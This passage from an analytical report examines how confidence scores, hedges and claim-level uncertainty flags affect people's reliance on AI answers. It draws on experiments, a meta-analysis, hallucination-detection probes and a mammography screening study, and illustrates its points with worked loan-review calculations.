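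In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 94 people. Participants read a short profile from US census data, predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction and made a final choice. The AI's confidence scores were well calibrated on the 20 cases. It was right on nine of the ten cases where its scores averaged 90%, and on six of the ten where they averaged 60%.

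Participants with worse-calibrated confidence tended to show more overreliance (correlation of 0.34) and more underreliance (0.40). Part of this link comes from the older way of counting reliance errors. It ignores participants' first answers, so people who were bad at the task also did badly on these measures.

In the same study, 50 participants saw the AI's scores and 44 did not. The scores made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. Bo and colleagues found the same trade-off with disclaimers and highlighting.

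In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues tried to bring people's confidence in their own predictions closer to their actual accuracy. All 117 participants saw the AI's scores, but 57 first had a practice session. After each practice prediction, they learned the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. These participants later made more accurate final decisions than the others and rejected fewer right answers from the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence.

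The practice session may have improved participants' own predictions more than their use of the scores. Those who practiced were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 75% for the AI alone, and the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy. When they had first disagreed with the AI, their final accuracy was not significantly better than the other group's. Overreliance did not fall significantly either.

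In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the results also depended on how sure people were of their own first answers. Across all participants, seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and adding the model's stated confidence brought no significant further gain. But overconfidence rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 points with the score as well. People who had been fairly sure of their first answers hardly changed. Among those who had been less sure, the answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0, while the answer and score together raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1.

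Inflated confidence can be expensive when an analyst decides how much to lend, though it doesn't matter much when the analyst only has to answer yes or no. Sun and colleagues use a simple economic model to show that a person who invests more when they feel surer can end up worse off after seeing AI advice, even if the advice makes their answers more accurate.

### When people and the AI find the same cases hard

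People can also respond sensibly to a score without benefiting from it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 people recruited online an income prediction task. Each person judged 40 profiles, spread evenly over five bands of AI confidence from 50% to 100%. Half saw the AI's confidence, expressed as "correct *N* times out of 10" on similar people. The scores were well calibrated.

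Without confidence scores, people chose the AI's prediction over their own about equally often regardless of how confident the AI was. With scores, they chose it more often when its confidence was above 80%, while lower scores made little difference. The scores therefore brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability, but people's final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the AI and the participants were weak on the same cases. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate than the participants in every confidence band, even the lowest. People usually agreed with the AI already when its confidence was high, so extra trust changed few decisions. Their own answers were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low.

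Suppose an AI gives half of its answers a confidence score of 95% and the other half 55%, and both scores are accurate. Someone who always follows the AI will be right 75% of the time. Two other people decide to follow it only when the score is 95% and to use their own judgement otherwise.

| | Own accuracy on the 95% cases | Own accuracy on the 55% cases | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same cases hard as the AI | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
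| Knows something the AI doesn't | 80% | 65% | 80% |

Both people treat the score the same way, but only the second does better than the AI alone. The first would do best to ignore the score and accept every answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give people knowledge that the model lacked. Half of the participants worked with a model that had no information on marital status, and the researchers pointed out to them that they had this extra information. It made little difference, but the model was right 83% of the time without marital status and 84% with it, so the extra information can't have helped much.

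Other experiments gave people a better chance to correct the AI. In the study by Sun and colleagues, people and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence levels. In the skin cancer study, most participants had the right answer on two of the three images that the AI got wrong. Showing the scores still did not significantly improve accuracy in the first study, and it did not reduce overreliance in the second. But in both studies, the scores were poor where people most needed them. The language models were overconfident throughout, and the skin cancer model gave raw scores of 94% and 82% to the two errors that most people could have corrected. These studies therefore don't show what happens when an overseer has different knowledge from the AI and also gets reliable scores.

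Lack of practice is less likely to explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because their participants had 20 practice cases with the correct answers and learned the outcome after each of the 40 main cases. Berger and colleagues found that few experiments in this field give people such feedback.

### Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers

A score that influences people will also mislead them when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers described it as highly, moderately or slightly confident in each answer. They used words instead of percentages because people disagree about what percentages mean, and even published studies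 differ on whether 75% is high or medium confidence.

On eight puzzles, the label fitted the answer because the AI was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 points after people saw the advice. On seven puzzles, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points. On the remaining five, the AI had medium confidence.

The researchers call the fitting labels "calibrated", but their standard is stricter than usual calibration, which allows for some confident errors. No real system can make the label fit every time, so the 20-point gain is not an estimate of what better calibration would achieve. The study also had no group that saw the advice without labels. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

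The results suggest that people followed the labels. The researchers calculated an index of how often people with a wrong first answer rejected correct advice. Values above 1 mean that rejection was more common than acceptance. The index was 5.96 for low-confidence advice and 0.53 for high-confidence advice. A similar index for giving up a right answer in favour of wrong advice was 0.14 with low confidence and 0.46 with high confidence. Low-confidence labels protected people from some errors but also led them to reject a great deal of correct advice.

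### Hedges about the whole answer

Chatbots more often express doubt about a whole answer in words, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like the answer is yes". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such hedges with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot search tool, half of which were wrong. One saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and one saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". The hedges appeared on a random half of the answers, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

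| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised people's accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. Overreliance fell but did not disappear. When the AI was wrong, people were right 64.7% of the time if they saw no AI answer, 52.0% if they saw its answer with a first-person hedge, and 33.0% if they saw its answer without a hedge.

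Unlike the experiments with income profiles and logic puzzles, this one let people search for more information. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. In the group without AI, people reported searching for 92.9% of answers. Seeing an AI answer therefore reduced searching far more than a hedge increased it. These self-reported figures may be too high, because participants said they had read the linked sources about twice as often as the software recorded them clicking on a link.

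The benefit of a hedge depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy rises by 2.7 points on average. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, randomly placed first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 1.9 points, and impersonal hedges would lower it by about nine points.

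These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and they leave out a possible benefit of hedges. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges, perhaps because seeing hedges on other answers had made them more careful. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should also do better than random ones. The same change in the error rate would reverse the result for people without AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who saw its answers without hedges would be right about 83% of the time, and people working alone about 77%.

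People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future. The hedges gave no reason for the doubt, so people had to guess what they meant, and their guesses differed. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

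### Results across many experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 370 results from 106 experiments, found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers suggest that the field put less effort into confidence displays and explanations, and more into which tasks people and AI share and how they divide the work.

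This is the broadest evidence available, but it can't rule out a useful effect. The analysis compared experiments that showed confidence with experiments that didn't, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Results varied widely, and the factors the researchers recorded explain only part of the variation. They recorded whether people saw a confidence score, but not whether it was calibrated or how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The average effect across good and bad scores could be near zero even if good scores help.

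The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they include little evidence on today's language models. About 85% of the results come from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options, and a loan summary is not such a task.

When people were better at the task than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation of their own result.

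Scores did help in some experiments. Kim and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence made people better at judging the tone of texts and answering questions. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was.

As with the used-car prices, a gain of this second kind may come simply from people accepting more advice. Zhang and colleagues make this point about an earlier study of deceptive texts, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Telling people how accurate the AI was and explaining its answers improved their results, but did so by making them accept more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

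### Where one number is most useful

The strongest case for confidence scores is work that produces more answers than anyone could read. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan summaries, 100 of which contain a serious error, and its staff have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will check about 20 of the faulty summaries. If they choose the 200 with the lowest scores, and 60 of the faulty summaries are among them, they will check three times as many. A computer can sort the summaries by score immediately, but written doubts about unopened filings or smudged digits have no obvious order until someone decides how serious each one is.

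A score can also set a threshold for automatic acceptance. Let *p* be the probability that a summary is right, *C* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. If a check finds every error, checking is worthwhile when:

*p* < 1 − *C* ÷ *L*

If a check costs $50 and a missed error costs $1,000 on average, staff should check every summary with a score below 95%. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated.

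How well a confidence threshold works depends on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested question-answering agents. If a person checked every answer scored below 90, they would check 26 of Fable 5's 123 answers, and about five errors would get through. GPT-5.6 Sol never scored an answer below 90, so none of its answers would be checked and all 21 errors would get through.

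People can also use scores to divide work between themselves and the AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, half of the participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI before they saw its prediction. They handed over more cases when the score was high, just as the other participants accepted more predictions. But sending the low-scoring cases to the participants would not have helped, because the AI was more accurate than they were even on those cases. Sending a case to a person makes sense when the person has more information than the AI, more time, or a way to check, such as opening the original filing.

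There is little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people or AI in advance. On average, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

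## Why naming a doubtful claim could help, and when it could not

A bank can use confidence scores to decide which loan summaries its staff should check, but a single score for a summary doesn't show an analyst which claim to check first. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". Only the year is wrong, since the physics prize came in 1903. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain), the whole sentence gets an illustrative score of 0.52. Scored separately, "Polish physicist" gets 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" gets 0.12 and "1901" gets 0.81, so a reader can go straight to the year.

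A confidence score is therefore suited to deciding whether to accept a whole answer, reject it or pass it to someone else, while a specific doubt is suited to deciding which part of the answer to check.

### What a check is worth

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the amount by which it lowers a person's expected loss if the person makes the best possible use of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses this definition to compare the usefulness of different signals. For a single claim, and with the cost of the check subtracted:

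net value of a check = P(claim is false) × gain from finding out − cost of the check

Checking a doubtful claim has no benefit if the analyst would make the same decision whether or not the claim is right. Suppose the revenue figure in a loan summary has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong figure would lead to a loan that loses $20,000, and opening the filing takes $50 of the analyst's time. The check is worth 0.10 × 20,000 − 50 = $1,950. If the number of staff has a 30% chance of being wrong but doesn't affect the loan decision, checking it is worth −$50. A specific doubt gives the analyst some idea of how likely a claim is to be wrong, but only the analyst knows what an error would cost.

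People often gain much less from information than they could in theory. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the information value available in the task, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions reached only 30%. The calculations below assume a careful reader, so they show the most a warning could achieve.

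### Twenty claims and four checks

Suppose a report has 20 claims, two of them false, and an overseer has time to check four. Each check settles whether a claim is true. If the overseer has only a confidence score for the whole report, suppose they pick the four at random. The checks then catch an average of 4 × 2/20 = 0.4 errors. The chance of missing both errors is 63%, by a formula that *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses for partial checks.

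The overseer may also notice an error without checking, because a figure looks odd or two statements clash. If we assume that this ordinary suspicion catches 30% of the errors that the checks miss, it adds 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, for a total of 0.88. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which 607 journal reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine planted major errors, or 29%. Reviewers read papers to find flaws, so a hurried overseer might notice fewer.

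Now suppose the system flags four claims and the overseer checks those four. If the flag recall is *r*, the checks catch 2*r* errors. The total depends on whether the overseer still reads the 16 unflagged claims with suspicion:

- suspicion survives: 2*r* + 0.3 × (2 − 2*r*) = 0.6 + 1.4*r*
- suspicion vanishes: 2*r*

Flags beat random checks if the total exceeds 0.88. This requires a recall above 0.2 if suspicion persists and above 0.44 if it disappears. Four flags placed at random would have a recall of 0.2, so any flags better than chance are an improvement while suspicion persists. Even at a recall of 0.44, flag precision is only 22%, so on average about three of the four flags mark true claims.

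| | Caught by checks | Caught by suspicion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, random checks | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Recall 0.3, suspicion survives | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Recall 0.3, suspicion vanishes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Recall 0.6, suspicion survives | 1.20 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| Recall 0.6, suspicion vanishes | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Flags that mark 30% of errors (a recall of 0.3) help an overseer who stays suspicious of unflagged claims and harm one who doesn't. If suspicion falls by half, so that the overseer notices 15% of the unflagged errors, flags must mark about 34% of errors to break even. Later sections cover how good real flags are and how far suspicion actually falls.

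Experienced analysts know which figures tend to go wrong, so random checking is a low standard for them. If an analyst's own choice of four claims would catch half the errors, flags need a recall above 0.5 when the analyst stays suspicious of unflagged claims, and above 0.65 when that suspicion disappears. The calculation also assumes that suspicion works equally well on whatever errors the flags miss. If the system flags smudged digits that anyone would have noticed, the remaining errors will be harder to spot, and the flags will add less than the table suggests.

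Longer reports make random checks less useful. With 80 claims and still only two errors, four random checks catch 0.1 errors on average, and the break-even recalls fall to 0.05 and about 0.34. But the system then has many more true claims that it could flag by mistake.

Checks that find nothing wrong also provide evidence about the rest of the report, and Bańka and Chudziak calculate how much. Suppose a report of 20 claims is equally likely to have no errors or two. If an overseer checks four claims at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the report is free of errors rises from 50% to only 61%. Reaching 80% takes ten random checks. Now suppose the system flags four claims in every report, and each error has a 60% chance of being flagged, independently of the other. If all four flagged claims turn out to be true, the probability that the report is free of errors is 86%. Checking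 the four flagged claims therefore gives stronger evidence than ten random checks, but only to an overseer who knows how often the flags catch errors.

### When checks are expensive or one claim decides

Suppose there is no limit of four checks, but each check has a price and each missed error costs $1,000. Flag recall is still 0.6, and we assume that suspicion still catches 30% of errors in unchecked claims. A flagged claim is false 30% of the time, so checking it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × $1,000 = $210 before subtracting the price of the check. The same calculation gives $70 for a claim in a report without flags and $35 for an unflagged claim in a report with them.

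If a check costs less than $35, the overseer should check all 20 claims, and the flags affect only the order of checking. Between $35 and $70, the flags save money by letting the overseer skip 16 claims that would otherwise have been worth checking. Between $70 and $210, only the flagged claims are worth checking. Above $210, no claim is worth checking, and a confidence score is more useful than the flags for deciding whether to use the report at all.

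The calculation changes if the whole decision depends on one claim. An analyst who knows that the loan depends on revenue will check the revenue figure first, with or without a flag. If the analyst instead spends all four checks on flagged claims, the chance of catching a wrong revenue figure falls from 100% to the flag recall, 60% in this example. Checking revenue first and using the flags to choose the other three checks avoids this loss. If the analyst doesn't know which claim matters most, a flag on that claim is more valuable, provided it also explains what depends on the claim.

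### When the overseer cannot check

Some overseers have no access to the sources, or no time to open them. They can only accept or reject the report, so they need to know how likely it is to be good enough. If *V* is the gain from accepting a reliable report and *L* the loss from accepting an unreliable one, Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting is worthwhile when:

P(report is reliable) ≥ *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

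If accepting a correct report gains $1,000 and accepting a wrong one loses $4,000, accepting is worthwhile only when the report is more than 80% likely to be correct. A calibrated score of 82% for the whole report is just enough to accept it. A stated doubt such as "I could not open the 2024 filing" leaves the overseer to guess the probability, so the score is more useful here, as long as it refers to the whole report.

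A specific doubt still has some use if the overseer can act on part of the report. If the flags have a recall of 0.6, an overseer who deletes the four flagged claims removes an average of 1.2 false claims and 2.8 true ones. That may be worthwhile in a press release, but not in a list of drug allergies. A specific doubt can also make a report with a low score usable, for example if the only doubtful claim is the number of staff and the decision doesn't depend on it.

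### A thousand reports

With many reports to sort, an overseer has to choose both a report and a claim within it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 reports contain two errors each, the rest contain none, and staff have time for four checks on each of 200 reports. As in the previous section's example, suppose that 200 reports chosen at random include 20 of the faulty ones, while the 200 with the lowest scores include 60. The flag recall is again 0.6. Leaving suspicion aside, the checks catch this many of the 200 errors:

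| | Four random claims | Four flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reports chosen at random | 8 | 24 |
| Reports with the lowest scores | 24 | 72 |

Either warning alone triples the number of errors caught, and the two together multiply it by nine. The gain would be smaller if the flags were less effective on the reports that the scores pick out. A system that rates every claim can also combine those ratings into a score for the whole answer, as *SPANUQ* does, but a single score can't be split back into ratings for each claim.

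*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women screened for breast cancer at 12 sites in Germany. The AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, judging each examination as a whole. Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag.

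The system could also alert radiologists to particular regions of the image. A radiologist first read the examination without this help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the system rated the examination highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on these examinations. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only about 9% of the alerts led to a diagnosis, but a second look takes a minute or two and a missed cancer can be fatal. Because the alert came after the radiologist's own reading, it couldn't make that reading less careful, as a flag shown beforehand might.

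After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system. A Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women found a similar difference, 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000, with 44.2% less reading work, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). In that trial too, the AI both sorted examinations and helped radiologists find cancers in the images, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Neither study can show how much each function contributed. The German alerts also concerned possible errors in the radiologist's reading, whereas a specific doubt concerns a possible error in the AI's own output.

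### Explanations that people can verify

All these gains from flags depend on whether the overseer can find out if a flagged claim is true. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues similarly that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person without an explanation must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive shows what influenced the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

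Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the two together failed to beat the better of the two alone in 21. They succeeded in the remaining three, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

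Being able to verify an AI's answers can make even a poor system useful. In one example, an AI that picks from 1,000 possible labels is right 10% of the time, and people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help would reach 82% by accepting the AI's correct answers and answering the rest themselves.

The pattern is striking, but the evidence for its cause is weak. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The tasks also differ. The five successes include mazes and trivia questions, whose answers a person can recognise as correct, while many of the failures involve predicting crime, income or prices. The type of task, rather than the explanations, could account for the difference in results. A convincing test would keep the task the same and vary only how easily people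 could verify the answer.

In an apparent counterexample, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations based on similar examples helped people and AI together outperform either alone. They attribute such gains to people's intuitions, including intuitions about the AI's limits, which can lead people to override a prediction without proving it wrong. Fok and Weld cite this study, though it is not among their 29 results. They accept that explanations can sometimes expose an AI's errors in this way but consider such cases rare.

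The argument implies that "the 2024 filing would not open" is more useful than "I am unsure about the quality of the management", because the analyst can check the filing. But Fok and Weld class loan applications among the tasks that may have no verifiable answer. An analyst can verify last year's revenue, but not whether the company will repay the loan. A specific doubt can therefore help to correct the facts behind a decision, but the hardest part still depends on judgement.

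### Whether people bother to check

An overseer who could verify a claim may still not do it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort and reward of working on the task, alone or by verifying the AI's answer, against the ease of accepting that answer. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes verification much easier.

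Researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In an experiment with 340 people, highlighting the path led people to accept fewer wrong answers in large mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

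Making the error more obvious helped further. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Among 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

On this account, a specific doubt should help most in a long report, where finding the weak claim unaided would take hours, and least in a two-line answer. It should also help more when the system links to the page that would settle the doubt. But the maze explanations were unusually good because the wrong path itself contained the proof of the error, whereas an analyst who sees a flag on a revenue figure still has to open the filing to check it. The maze task also had low stakes, and its participants were online workers.

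Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting would also reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, but it did not. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. Unless someone measures the effort in advance, the account can explain any failure by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to follow. The researchers did try to measure how much people valued explanations, by asking how much pay they would give up to have one. People gave up more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, yet highlighting had not clearly reduced overreliance in either. People may like an explanation because it saves them work and still not use it to catch errors.

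Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop general rules about whether and when to follow the AI. If so, making one check easier may change nothing, because the person never considers whether checking that case is worth the effort. Consistent with this, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* that explanations made people faster in a game and a simulated radiology task, but did not reduce excessive reliance on the system and sometimes increased it.

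The two accounts are compatible if people choose their general rules partly by weighing effort against reward, as the effect of the bonus suggests. But they lead to different predictions about how people respond to a single warning. If analysts weigh each case, a sentence about an unopened filing should prompt a five-minute check whenever the loan is large enough. If they habitually accept summaries that read well, many will pass over the sentence and approve the loan.

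## How models identify doubtful claims

In the example of 20 claims and four checks, flags had to mark more than 20% of the errors to help an overseer who still doubted the unflagged claims, and more than 44% to help one who didn't. Whether real flags reach those levels depends on how a system produces them. Most methods split the answer into claims, score each claim, flag those that score below a threshold and show the flagged answer to the overseer.

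Suppose the loan summary contains this paragraph:

> Revenue in 2024 was $4 million, up 12% on 2023. The company owes $3 million to two banks and has 240 staff. A former supplier is suing it.

### Splitting the text

A language model usually splits the text into claims. Here it would list six: the revenue, its growth, the amount of debt, the lenders, the number of staff and the lawsuit. If a flag covered the whole second sentence, the analyst would have to work out which of its three claims was doubtful.

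*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared error detection in individual claims and whole sentences. Five language models wrote biographies and facts about science and geography. Between 65% and 79% of their claims were correct, but only 35% to 58% of their sentences were free of errors. Wrong claims were easier to detect than wrong sentences, with a best AUROC of 0.80 for claims and 0.72 for sentences.

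Splitting text into very small claims can make correct claims look doubtful. Some methods turn each claim into a question, ask it several times and compare the answers. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question might be what her profession was. "Comedian", "writer" and "presenter" are also correct answers, so disagreement among them doesn't indicate an error.

A claim the splitter misses gets no score or flag. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for answering questions about research papers, found 88% of the claims people had marked in a set of biology texts. Only 63% of the claims it extracted matched a claim people had marked, but most of the rest were valid claims that people had merged or left out.

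### Scoring by agreement

To score the six claims by agreement, the system writes the summary ten more times and compares each claim with each new version. The results might look like this:

| Claim | Runs that support it | Runs that contradict it | Runs that don't mention it | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $4 million | 9 | 1 | 0 | True |
| Revenue grew 12% | 4 | 6 | 0 | False |
| Debts are $3 million | 6 | 4 | 0 | True |
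| The lenders are two banks | 5 | 0 | 5 | True |
| There are 240 staff | 10 | 0 | 0 | False |
| A former supplier is suing | 10 | 0 | 0 | True |

Researchers differ in how they count silent runs. In *SPANUQ*, the source of the Marie Curie example, Zhang and colleagues leave them out and divide the number of contradictions by the number of runs that take a position. This gives the claim about the banks an uncertainty of zero. If the score is instead the share of all runs that support a claim, the same claim gets only 50%.

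Treating a claim's absence from other runs as evidence against it worked better in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, for every model and both sets of questions. This is plausibly because a model seldom invents the same detail twice. But their models wrote from memory. A model summarizing a filing may leave the lenders out of some runs because they seem unimportant.

The best agreement method in each test had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. A more elaborate method, which maps the links between all the claims in all the runs, did at most about 0.01 better than counting support. Runs after the fifth added little. The scores were useful for ranking claims but too poorly calibrated for an overseer to read as probabilities.

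### Word probabilities, probes and the model's own statement

Word probabilities take little extra computation because the model produces them anyway, but they reflect the wording. A true statement that someone was "born in 1879 in Ulm" can look doubtful because the date and place are unusual.

*VERGE* (Hooman, 2026) used such probabilities to look for missed symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes. The system flagged 571 cases in which a model had answered that a symptom was absent but had given "yes" a substantial probability. Only 53 (9.3%) were errors. When the system reviewed the flagged cases again, it corrected five of the 53 and introduced 35 new errors.

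A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, **h**. A simple probe multiplies them by learned weights **w**, adds a constant *b* and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function σ:

probability that the token belongs to an error = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to find invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. A second model with web search labelled the training examples. The table shows the share of invented items each method flagged in long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of the real items.

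| | General factual questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 30% | 24% |
| Agreement in meaning across runs | 39% | 26% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 65% |
| Probe trained with small changes to the model | 72% | 71% |

The probes did far better, even though their training did not include the medical questions. Part of their advantage may come from the test, because the same kind of web search produced the labels for both training and scoring. Those labels contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Because the probes detect invented things, they may miss a false relation between real ones, such as a summary that says a supplier is suing the company when the company is suing the supplier.

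The probe in *SPANUQ* both finds the claims in an answer and scores them. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question once and then 20 more times, and trained the probe to predict what share of the 20 runs would contradict each claim in the first answer. After training, the probe needs only the first answer and adds less than 3% to the computing time. It reached an AUROC of 0.939 for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. That figure measures how well the probe predicts disagreement between runs, so it isn't comparable with results that measure how well a probe separates true claims from false ones.

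The simplest method is to ask the model about each claim. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the model's stated confidence in a claim was less useful than agreement between runs. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether its claims were true and measured the probability it gave to "True". It favoured "True" for 93.8% of the claims, so its answers did almost nothing to separate true claims from false ones.

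### Setting a threshold and showing the result

In the loan paragraph, a system that flags claims with less than 50% support flags only the growth figure. Flag precision is 100%, but flag recall is 50% because the system misses the wrong staff number. Raising the threshold to 70% also flags the debts and the lenders, which lowers precision to 33% without improving recall. Every run repeats the wrong staff number, so the system would have to flag all six claims to catch it.

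Zhang and colleagues measured this trade on real answers. Five people checked 2,000 of Qwen3-14B's claims against outside references and found 18.6% of them false. The researchers report how many errors remain after removing the claims that the probe rates as most uncertain, and from those figures one can calculate recall and precision:

| Share of claims flagged | Flag recall | Flag precision | Errors among unflagged claims |
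|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 51% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 75% | 35% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 86% | 27% | 6.3% |

Flagging 20% of claims means four flags in a report of 20 claims. A recall of 55% is above both break-even levels, so these flags would help even an overseer who stopped doubting the unflagged claims. Flags based on word probabilities had a recall of about 35% when the same share of claims was flagged, which would help only an overseer who kept doubting the unflagged claims. The comparison is rough because only 10% of the claims in the earlier example were false.

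The study also shows that a confidence score for a whole answer is a poor guide to which of its claims are wrong. The researchers gave every claim in an answer the model's stated confidence in that answer. Flagging the 20% of claims with the lowest scores caught about 29% of the errors, while flagging claims at random would catch 20%. Some of this weakness comes from using the model's stated percentages, which are unreliable in any case.

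The paper reports that the probe outperforms all the methods that use repeated runs, but the versions tested give every claim in an answer the same score. The human checks suggest that comparing the 20 runs claim by claim is more accurate than the probe. Flagging every claim with a contradiction rate of at least 20% would have marked 22% of the claims and caught 76% of the errors, with a precision of 64%. But the probe avoids 20 extra runs and the work of comparing them.

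A recall figure means little without the number of false flags. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that a system that checks computer code can reach any recall by flagging more of the code. The paper's own auditor had a recall of 30.0% and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the sound code.

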